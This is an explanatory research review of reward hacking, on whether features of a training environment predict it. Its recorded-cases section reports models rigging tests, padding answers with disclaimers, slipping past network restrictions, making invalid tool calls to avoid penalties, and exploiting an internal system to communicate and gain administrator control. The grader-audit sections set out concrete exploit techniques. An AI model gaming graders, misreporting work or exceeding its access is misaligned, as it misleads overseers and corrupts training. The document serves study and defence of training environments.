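# Predicting reward hacking from the design of training environments

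## How a training environment pays reward, and what would count as a warning sign

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model earns high reward in training without doing what its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a formula, so they score something they can compute. Sometimes the easiest way to get a high score does not complete the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) discussed the same example under the name "specification gaming", and both terms are still in use.

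Language models now do this too, often in coding tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes AI agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests checking their work, exploit the tests themselves, and reason openly about fooling the grader. Developers tend to learn of it late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that when a language model does the scoring, hacking often becomes visible only after a run has derailed. Yet the tasks, tools and scoring programs exist before the run begins. If something measurable about them predicted hacking, developers could repair them first, or at least know which runs to watch.

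### One coding task, from prompt to reward

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a freely downloadable language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to fix bugs in real Python projects. One task comes from DeepChem, a library for machine learning in chemistry. DeepChem stores large datasets on disk in pieces called shards, and a bug made a dataset report the wrong number of rows after a program replaced a shard with a shorter one.

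For a task like this, the model receives a prompt containing the bug report and access to a sandbox, an isolated computer holding a snapshot of the project's files. It can run shell commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. The prompt explains these tools, advises reproducing the bug first, and forbids changing the existing tests or adding new ones. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one command, and the sandbox returns the output. The attempt ends when the model submits or reaches the limit on turns, which Golubev and colleagues set at 40 early in training and 80 later. An attempt, from prompt to reward, is called a rollout or episode.

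The DeepChem test then builds a dataset of ten rows, drops the first row, writes the rest back, and checks that the dataset reports nine. The project's programmers fixed the bug by adding one line, but the tests don't compare patches with that fix. Any patch that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Golubev and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for long attempts that rises steadily from 0 at ten turns to 1 at the turn limit. Under the 40-turn limit, a passing patch that took 25 turns gets a reward of 0.5.

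A training environment consists of the task, the starting files, the tools, the turn limit and the grader, which is whatever turns a model's work into reward. In the DeepChem task, the grader is a test suite. For mathematics, it is often a rule that compares the final answer with a known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rewards of this kind. The model's developers avoided neural reward models, which are separate networks trained to score answers, because they had seen reward hacking with them in large-scale training. Where no rule can check an answer, developers often use another language model as the judge.

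Golubev and colleagues narrowed 21,336 tasks to 7,249, partly by removing those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 repeated runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing problems, the model's success rate rose from 11% to 20% after a round of imitating its own successful attempts, and to 39% after reinforcement learning. A test suite can therefore be useful for training without being perfect. But checking for inconsistent results removes only unstable tests, so a test that accepts the same wrong patch in all 50 runs would pass the check.

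### How GRPO turns reward into an update

How reward changes behaviour determines which accidents training repeats. Golubev and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and many experiments on reward hacking use. The "policy" is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability.

GRPO has the policy attempt the same prompt several times (ten, for Golubev and colleagues) and compares each attempt with the rest of its group. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to have gone. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's average as the yardstick. The resulting number is the advantage:

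advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of ten rollouts on the DeepChem task pass, and we ignore the length penalty, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each passing rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 2, and each failing one has −0.5. The update makes the text of passing rollouts more probable and the text of failing ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the line that fixed the bug. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and the original method adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference model.

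When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) aims to address this limitation. Dr. GRPO, one of several refinements that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, drops the division by the standard deviation from the advantage formula, which changes how much a rare success counts.

The advantage is calculated only from rewards, so if one of the two passing rollouts repaired DeepChem and the other merely satisfied the test, both have an advantage of 2. The update uses only rollouts that the policy has produced, so a flaw in the grader that no rollout triggers is never rewarded.

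Two quantities matter at the start of a run: propensity, which is how often the policy produces a given kind of exploit before training, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers of that kind that the grader accepts as correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two and call the result exposure. If an exploit appears in 2% of rollouts and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 1.2%, or about three rewarded rollouts in a training step of 256 rollouts.

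### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, broadly defined, is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A loophole is a flaw in the environment that makes this possible. Researchers have narrowed the broad definition in different ways, so the same run can count as reward hacking under one definition but not another.

Wang and colleagues, who study language-model judges, treat the judge's score as a sum of true quality, bias and noise. They define hacking as a rise in average bias over training while average true quality stays level or falls. Their definition describes a trend across a run, whereas *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) labels individual rollouts. In one of *SimHack*'s coding environments, the model can write its own test function, and a rollout counts as a hack if that function is rigged, even when the program also solves the problem. A run full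 of such rollouts would count as hacking under *SimHack*'s definition, but not under Wang and colleagues' definition if true quality kept rising.

Studies also differ in how they define onset, the training step at which hacking passes some threshold. Deng and colleagues put it at the first step where half the rollouts are hacks. Lyu and colleagues put it where accepted exploits of one kind rise five percentage points above their starting share and stay there for two consecutive checks. Comparing raw onset steps between the two studies would therefore tell us little.

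A more serious mistake is to confuse three situations that can all look like wrong work earning reward. The DeepChem task can illustrate each one.

**The grader accepts an honest mistake.** DeepChem stores weights and identifiers alongside its data and labels, but the test checks only the row counts for data and labels. A model that tried to fix the bug but corrected only those two, leaving the weights and identifiers out of date, would pass. Mistakes like this are often rewarded. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied three families of models and found that in 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. But the share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over training, and the models already made most of these errors before it began. The paper describes the errors as "selected, not taught",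 at least within the length of training it measured.

**The policy finds a shortcut by chance.** Suppose one rollout in a thousand contains a patch that subtracts one from the row count whenever a program replaces a shard. This patch passes the test but is wrong in nearly every other case. It can arise without any plan to exploit the test. The rollout earns reward, so the update makes similar patches more likely in the next batch. Whether this process starts depends on the policy as well as the grader. In its review of research on faulty graders, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) says that a consistent grader error is exploitable only if the policy can reach whatever triggers it.

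**The policy seeks reward.** Here the model reasons, or computes internally, about what the hidden test probably checks, and writes its patch to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reserve the term reward-seeking for a policy that represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. They stress that a model can consistently reach high reward without representing reward. A reward-seeking model might well write the correct DeepChem fix, because that is a reliable way to pass, so it acts like a well-meaning model as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

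Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise to finish its task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Something in the training had made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

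Testing the grader alone is enough to count accepted mistakes. Predicting whether a policy will stumble on an exploit requires considering the grader and the policy together. Seeking is harder to predict, because a policy that looks for loopholes may produce exploits in a new environment that it never showed in an old one. If so, its propensity to exploit in the old environment is a poor guide to its behavior in the new one.

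Cheating by a finished model is a separate matter. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploits that a model learns during training from unintended behaviour at deployment, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants detectable exploits in test environments to see which finished models use them. Such evaluations show how often a model cheats in a given setting, but because its parameters do not change during the test, they do not show whether training in that setting would make the cheating spread.

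### The candidate features and three tests for them

Five features of environments are plausible predictors of reward hacking. Grader errors are the obvious one. Another is leaks, where the model may be able to find the answer or the test itself. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment for debugging training jobs, an early version of which leaked its answers in the data attached to each prompt. Showing the leak's effect didn't require training a model. A simple keyword rule got a perfect score of 1.000 before the developers closed the leak and 0.296 afterward.

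Episode length may matter because a model has more opportunities to hack the reward in 80 turns than in 40. Tool access may matter because a shell lets a model read and change files that a model answering a mathematics question could not reach. Difficulty determines how often a model can earn reward honestly, and therefore how much more it could earn by using an exploit.

An environment audit looks for loopholes in tasks, tools and graders. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this for coding tasks by running candidate exploits. A policy audit looks for unwanted tendencies in a trained model's behaviour, reasoning or internal states, as the o3 experiment did.

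To count as a leading indicator, a feature should meet three criteria. First, it must be measurable before training starts, which rules out some useful signals. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models became better at predicting what a flawed test would accept, and then began to reason about exploits, before sustained hacking appeared. An engineer could stop a run based on these signs, but they appear only after training has started. Wang and colleagues found that hacking began later when the biased feature seldom accompanied good answers, and they measured how often the two occurred together over the first 60 steps of training. Samples from the starting policy might give a similar figure, though someone would have to check.

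The indicator must also predict hacking in runs that were not used to choose it. With a dozen runs and a long list of features, some feature will correlate with the outcome by chance. Lyu and colleagues took a threshold for exposure from runs with four judges and applied it to three judges they had held out, where it correctly predicted whether hacking would occur in eight of nine runs. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to a small model and forecast onset for a larger one under training recipes not used to fit it (a recipe is the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate). However, the prompts came from the same pool both times, and an indicator that works for new recipes might still fail in a new environment.

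Finally, a warning sign must predict more than we could learn by sampling the starting policy a few thousand times before training and counting the exploits. Deng and colleagues found that a higher hacking rate at the start did not always lead to an earlier onset of hacking. In the main experiment of Lyu and colleagues, 12 runs ended in exploitation, and the policy's initial propensity to use each loophole identified the one exploited first in only 2 of them. Multiplying that propensity by the grader's false-positive rate identified it in all 12, so the grader's errors added information in that experiment. This evidence comes from one small model, in which the researchers had planted the exploits by fine-tuning.

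Episode length and tool access may be less likely to pass this last test. If a shell makes cheating likelier only because the policy uses it to cheat, then sampling the policy in that environment already picks up the effect. Tool access would then be a cause of hacking, but a forecaster would learn nothing new from it. The exception is an exploit too rare to show up in a sample of practical size. Before any planting, Lyu and colleagues drew 174,760 responses from their model and found only 19 with any of the 14 kinds of exploit they were tracking. A sample of a few thousand would most likely have contained none, so the forecaster would have had to rely on the environment alone.

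## Recorded cases and the environment flaw behind each

Past cases of reward hacking can show forecasters what to look for when they have only the environment to examine. In most of these cases, the developers could identify the flaw afterwards. Some flaws would have been much harder to find beforehand than others, and the hardest were in environments where every task looked sound by itself.

### The boat race and other early cases

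An OpenAI program played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect how well a player raced. The program circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

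Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the failure to reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal. Shaping helps when an agent would rarely reach the goal by chance, but it can change which behaviour earns the most. One kind, potential-based shaping, avoids this. The designer gives every state of the game a value, Φ, and pays the agent the change in that value after each move:

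shaping reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

In the version without discounting, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the gains and losses cancel over a lap that returns the game to the same state, so circling earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, so an inspector could have asked before training whether any loop earns points. Reading the rules would have revealed that possibility. Finding out that circling the lagoon scored more than racing would have taken some play or simulation, because it depended on where the targets were and how quickly they came back.

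Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of reward hacking by 2020, with differing causes. In a Lego task, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one but rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. In a grasping task judged by a human, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. In a walking task, a simulated robot exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

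Someone reviewing the Lego reward might have predicted the exploit by asking what else would raise the bottom of a block. The walking robot's exploit was harder to predict, because the flaw was an assumption about the simulator's physics that the designer may never have thought about. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. A flaw can therefore cause no trouble for years, until a stronger policy trains in the environment.

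### Fooling the tests and the judge

Early programs mostly found their exploits by accident, but language models can find them by reasoning. MIRI reprints excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI models during training, which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published in March 2025. In one, the model noted that the tests only called the program's main function and checked what it returned, so it planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. In another, it considered making a verification function always return true. In a third, it planned to read a variable inside the test itself.

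Each of these plans would make the tests pass without the work. The tests either checked too little or left their own workings within reach of the model's code. A programmer looking for such weaknesses could probably have found them before training by submitting an empty or rigged program and seeing whether it passed. (When a model looks up a finished fix in a project's version history or on the web, the flaw is a leak, which calls for other checks.)

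An exploit in Gaia2 would have been harder to anticipate. Gaia2 is a set of tasks from Meta in which an agent works inside a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, describe a grader that compares every action that changes something on the phone with the actions a human annotator chose. A rule checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges whether details that can vary, such as the text of the reply, are equivalent to the annotator's.

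In the search tasks, the agent answers a question about the phone's contents and is graded only on its final message to the user. Nearly all the reward therefore depended on the language-model judge. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of this grader, the agent began to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one message, it said it would name the contact with the most calendar events, but then wrote nested template commands and never named anyone. The judge accepted this answer. In later experiments, Froger and colleagues added the same style check to every task, and the exploit stopped.

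They also tested the grader without training anything. They altered correct sequences of actions, some in ways that should change the verdict and some in ways that should not, and checked that the grader responded properly. They acknowledged that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". They then compared the grader with human labels on 450 runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. But those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, and a policy trained against a judge for many steps may write things that none of those models would. Even someone who thought to feed the judge code might have missed the weakness, because ordinary code may not fool it and training had selected the strings that did.

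### Cases in which no single task looked broken

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that didn't. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

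The caveats suggest an ordinary grader error. A simple test is to add disclaimers that contribute nothing to a fixed answer and see whether the score rises. The notes are harder to trace. Anthropic regards them as a habit that spread from environments with a reviewer to environments without one, so an inspector could have checked every line of a task with no reviewer and found nothing to explain them. Anthropic is reporting on its own training, and it gives no figures for how much either habit raised the reward.

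OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. The personality called for playful language, and the reward that encouraged it tended to favour metaphors with creatures in them.

OpenAI took several months to find this out. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's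 responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times as high as in the remaining responses.

OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, generated during training, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, which could spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its mentions of goblins rose again even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

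A slight preference in a grader can have a large effect. OpenAI does not name the training method, but GRPO shows how. Suppose eight of ten answers score 0.80 and the two that mention goblins score 0.81. The mean is 0.802 and the standard deviation is 0.004, so each goblin answer has an advantage of (0.81 − 0.802) ÷ 0.004 = 2. A passing patch had the same advantage in the DeepChem example, where the other patches failed completely. In practice, the answers would differ in quality, which would weaken the effect, but a consistent preference adds up over many groups.

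An inspector could have looked for this problem before training by sampling answers from the starting policy, scoring them with the Nerdy reward and listing the words associated with high scores. "Goblin" might have appeared on the list, but so would many other playful words, because the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The inspector would have had to recognize goblins as a problem and foresee that they would spread to users who had never asked for a nerdy assistant.

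Sometimes the flaw is in the code that turns attempts into updates. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes training a coding model that calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any attempt containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. Updates cannot directly reinforce a discarded attempt, but they can still make it more likely. On a task the model usually fails, updates lower the probability of its other attempts, and because probabilities must sum to one, the probability of invalid calls can rise. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

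Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. A clarifying question is often the right response, so any single transcript might not look like cheating. To find this flaw, an inspector would have had to compare the reward for making no edit with the expected reward for attempting a difficult one.

"Calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 also came from a fault in the training system. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later tested a method that takes real conversations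 with an older model, has the new model write the next reply and searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that it would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. However, the method audits a model that has already been trained, so it would have come too late to stop training from rewarding the behaviour.

In a more serious case reported by MIRI, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. MIRI argues that training under these conditions reinforced cooperation in looking for exploits, though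 it does not report how much reward the exploits earned. To find such a flaw, inspectors would need to look at what the sandboxes could reach, since inspecting tasks and graders one at a time would be unlikely to reveal it.

### Which flaws could inspection have found?

The developers' accounts at least partly explain how each flaw was found. Whether inspection could have caught it earlier is a matter of judgment, and hindsight makes most flaws look easier to find than they were.

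| Case | Flaw | Could inspection beforehand have found it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Targets pay again on every lap; progress pays nothing directly | Yes, by checking whether a loop earns points | The trained program's behaviour |
| OpenAI coding runs | Tests check too little or lie within reach of the model's code | Probably, by submitting empty or rigged programs | The models' written reasoning |
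| Gaia2 search tasks | Judge accepts meaningless code-like text | Only if a tester tried the right kind of text | The agent's messages during training experiments |
| Mythos Preview, caveats | Honesty reward pays for disclaimers | Probably, by adding empty disclaimers to fixed answers | Signs of hacking during the run |
| Mythos Preview, reviewer notes | Habit spreads from tasks with a reviewer to tasks without one | Unlikely, if inspectors take tasks one at a time | Notes in code comments and replies during the run |
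| Goblins | Personality reward favours creature metaphors, and the habit spreads | Unlikely; the preference fitted the requested style | User complaints, then word counts and a comparison of scores |
| Composer, broken tool calls | Training discards invalid attempts | Yes, by checking what happens to every kind of failed attempt | The model's behaviour in training |
| GPT-5.1 calculator hacking | Bug rewards superficial web-tool use | Possibly, by scoring answers with pointless searches | The model's behaviour after release |
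| OpenAI's internal system | Models can reach and exploit a system outside their tasks | Possibly, by testing what the sandboxes can reach | A system crash |

Inspecting an environment seems most promising when someone can state the suspected exploit in advance and try it on the grader. It works less well when the behaviour is harmless in the environment that rewards it but causes problems elsewhere. An inspector would then need to consider the whole mix of environments and how behaviour carries over between them, which is much harder to measure than a grader's error rate.

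### The missing denominator

Recorded cases can help us decide which flaws to check for, but we cannot use them to measure how well any flaw predicts hacking. Each case starts with an environment in which a model hacked the reward, and the flaw is identified afterward. The collection therefore leaves out environments with similar flaws that no model exploited.

Suppose a developer trains a model in 1,000 environments and catches it hacking in ten, all of which have a flawed grader. If only 20 of the 1,000 graders were flawed, half of those led to hacking, and the flaw was an excellent warning sign. If 500 were flawed, only 2% of those led to hacking. A forecaster needs to know how often flawed environments get hacked, and can't learn this from the ten recorded cases because they would look the same in both situations. The cases show only that hacked environments have flaws, which is true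 of nearly all of them because reward hacking needs a loophole.

The same problem affects features that are not flaws in themselves. If 900 of the 1,000 environments gave the model a shell, and nine of the ten hacked environments were among them, the rate of hacking would be 1% with or without a shell. Someone who looked only at the ten hacked environments might still think shell access was dangerous.

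Published figures give a partial count of flawed environments. During a freeze on environment changes in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. That share includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, and Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged environments a model had exploited. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed environments to study the effects, and in simulations the model was willing to attack other systems to complete its task. Some of the 80 had been hacked in a real training run, and reviewers had found others to be hackable. Separate counts for these two groups, taken from the full set of environments, would help show how often models exploit the loopholes that reviewers find.

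Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports how often one exploit occurred across a sample of training episodes. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training and had another model summarize them and flag anything surprising. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. The behaviour was rare even where it could have worked and helped, so the review included episodes in which the model had the opportunity but did not take it.

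With 256 rollouts per training step, one success in 10,000 would mean about one every 39 steps. This is an average over all episodes, so if the successes came from a few environments with weak network barriers, the rate there could be far higher. To use barrier strength as a leading indicator, a forecaster would need separate rates for environments with weak and strong barriers.

Case collections also depend on what people notice and choose to report. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list that draws on several earlier ones, asks readers to submit missing "interesting examples". Goblins are easy to spot and fun to write about, but if the Nerdy reward had favoured a common word such as "perhaps", users might never have complained, and the same kind of flaw would have gone unrecorded. A forecaster who compares the known cases could therefore overestimate the danger of flaws that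 produce bizarre behaviour and underestimate the danger of those that produce plausible but wrong work.

The remark by Krakovna and colleagues about stronger algorithms implies that a flaw no policy has exploited yet can still be exploited later. A record of which environments were hacked therefore applies only to the policies and training recipes used. To find out whether a feature predicts hacking, researchers would have to measure it in every environment before training, train a known policy in all of them, and count the hacks in environments with and without the feature.

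## Measuring how often a grader accepts wrong work

Grader errors are the easiest of the candidate features to measure in advance, because measuring them requires no training. A tester submits wrong work and sees whether the grader accepts it. In the DeepChem task, the tester could submit the patch that always subtracts one from the row count. It is hard to produce wrong work that resembles what a policy might write, and to make sure that it is wrong.

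### Asking a model for wrong patches

Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* covers two collections of bug-fixing tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. Developers mostly use SWE-bench Verified to evaluate finished models, while R2E-Gym has 4,578 tasks for training models.

For each SWE-bench task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to pass the existing tests while making the program behave wrongly. Rajan applied each patch in a Docker container, an isolated copy of the project with everything it needs to run, and ran the project's own tests. In two further rounds, the model also received the logs of its failed attempts. A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed.

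Fourteen of 49 SWE-bench tasks, or about 29%, were hackable. The first round exposed nine and the later rounds five more. For R2E-Gym, Rajan drew 20 tasks from six projects and asked for a single patch each. One request failed and three patches would not apply, which left 16 usable tasks, four of them hackable. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 52%. The model calls cost $6.04 for SWE-bench and $8.29 for R2E-Gym, so 1,000 tasks would cost about $120 to $415 at those prices.

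The share of hackable tasks is different from the false-positive rate. Suppose a grader accepts a fraction f of wrong patches and a tester submits k of them, each with the same independent chance of passing. Then:

chance of finding the task hackable = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 10%, the chance of exposing the task is 10% with one patch, 27% with three and 65% with ten. A figure such as 29% therefore depends on how many patches the attacker tried, and Rajan treats it as a minimum.

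How often an attacker can fool a grader also depends on what the attacker can see. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three leading models looked for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks carried out in a computer terminal. The models could not read the graders' code, but they found ways to pass 323 tasks (16%) without doing the work. One task required a virtual display that would report three screen resolutions when queried. One model replaced the query command with a script that printed the three resolutions.

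In a separate experiment on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues let the attacker read the grader's code. The grader calculated speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the submission, so the attacker slowed down the reference and scored a speedup of 93,862 times. This trick did not appear in any of 49 attempts without access to the grader's code.

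The way tasks are counted can also change the measured rate. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the same number of successful hacks as Zhong and colleagues, 3,632, but finds 409 hackable environments among 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The difference comes entirely from one family of benchmarks with overlapping tasks, so it may reflect different ways of merging duplicates.

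Running a patch in Docker can show that it passes the tests, but not that it is wrong. Rajan's definition of a successful exploit assumes that the model followed the instruction to write a wrong patch, which models don't always do. When Zhong and colleagues had a language model review the attempts that passed, it classified a quarter of them as honest solutions, although every attacker had been told to cheat. They discarded those attempts, then checked 49 of the supposedly hackable environments by hand and found no mistakes. A similar review of Rajan's 14 tasks would make the 29% figure more reliable.

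### A quality score for each task

Rajan also combines several measurements into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35 × V + 0.30 × (1 − H) + 0.20 × F₁ + 0.15 × D

V measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of the attacker's patches that pass. F₁ measures how well the test results agree with a language model's verdicts on the same patches. D uses the pass rates of earlier models to estimate how much a model could learn from the task. Rajan keeps tasks that score above 0.70, repairs those between 0.40 and 0.70, and drops the rest. Of the 50 tasks in the original sample, 38 scored above 0.70, 11 scored between 0.40 and 0.70, and one scored below 0.40.

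Rajan chose the weights by judgment rather than fitting them to data. Averaging can hide a loophole. Suppose one in three wrong patches passes, but V is 0.9, F₁ is 0.8 and D is 0.6. The score is 0.315 + 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.765, so the task stays in the collection. In the audit, at least two hackable tasks must have scored high enough to keep, because 14 tasks were hackable and only 12 scored too low. A forecaster of reward hacking would probably do better to look at H alone, since a policy can exploit a loophole however good the task is otherwise.

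### Do models benefit from the weak tests?

To find out whether models write such patches, Rajan used the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For each submission, Rajan subtracted its pass rate on the 35 other tasks from its pass rate on the 14 hackable ones. The average difference was 25.64 percentage points, and it fell to 14.14 when Rajan compared tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult. The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. Rajan concludes that models produce wrong patches that pass, and do so more often on the hackable tasks.

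The sample is a weak basis for that conclusion. The 14 hackable tasks and the other 35 all come from two projects, the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The benchmark has ten more projects, where the gap could be larger, smaller or absent.

The number of submissions also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Rajan's 95% confidence interval, 11.80 to 16.48 points, is about as narrow as it would be if the 134 submissions were independent evidence, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks. Only 14 of those tasks are hackable, so each is worth about seven points of the hackable pass rate, and two that nearly every model passed instead of failing could produce the whole gap. If those two were easy for reasons unrelated to their tests, more submissions would not reveal it.

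Weak tests also pass honest mistakes like those in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, so a model could score higher on hackable tasks without exploiting anything on purpose. Honest mistakes and deliberate exploits inflate a benchmark score equally, but the distinction matters when forecasting reward hacking because honest mistakes may not become more common as training continues.

The gap could even arise without any wrong patches, if the tests on the other 35 tasks reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives good reason to suspect this. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. One test imported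 a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not requested in the description.

The tests that OpenAI describes mostly reject correct work, which is the opposite of the error behind Rajan's 29%, although Rajan cites OpenAI's finding as pointing in the same direction. The percentages also have different denominators. Rajan's is a share of 49 tasks that the audit attacked whether or not models usually solved them. OpenAI's is a share of 138 tasks that it chose because a strong model often failed them, which would leave out most tasks with lenient tests. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not audit the other 362.

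An overly strict test can also distort Rajan's comparison. A test that requires a particular function name rejects wrong patches as well as correct ones, so the audit would probably count its task as robust. Models would score badly on that task, which would widen the gap.

Memorization also complicates the measurement, because a model that remembers the official fix passes with a correct patch no matter how weak the tests are. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could recite the fix for Django task 11451 from a fragment of the task's description. Rajan tried to strengthen the tests for this task, among others.

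Running stronger tests on the patches that passed could separate these explanations. SWE-ABS, a project Rajan cites, did this and rejected 19.71% of the agents' patches that had passed the original tests, so models do submit wrong patches that pass. Comparing the rejected share between hackable and robust tasks would show how much of the 14 points comes from wrong work.

OpenAI later audited a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and this time counted lenient tests separately. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks was tests that accepted incomplete fixes, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures are well below 29%. But the reviewers closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and they were diagnosing flaws rather than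 trying to get wrong patches accepted.

### Repairs that reject the correct solution

Rajan then tried to repair the 11 tasks with middling scores. One model wrote new tests meant to block the known exploits, and a language-model judge read each test and decided, by majority vote over three samples, whether it would work. The judge approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran eight of the 24 approved tests. Only one worked as intended, passing on the project's correct solution and failing on the exploit. Six failed on the correct solution, and the last could not run in its test file. One of the six was written as if Django's `escape()` function decoded HTML, when it does the reverse. Another supplied the same argument twice and crashed. The judge had assessed the tests by what they were supposed to check and missed that the code did something else.

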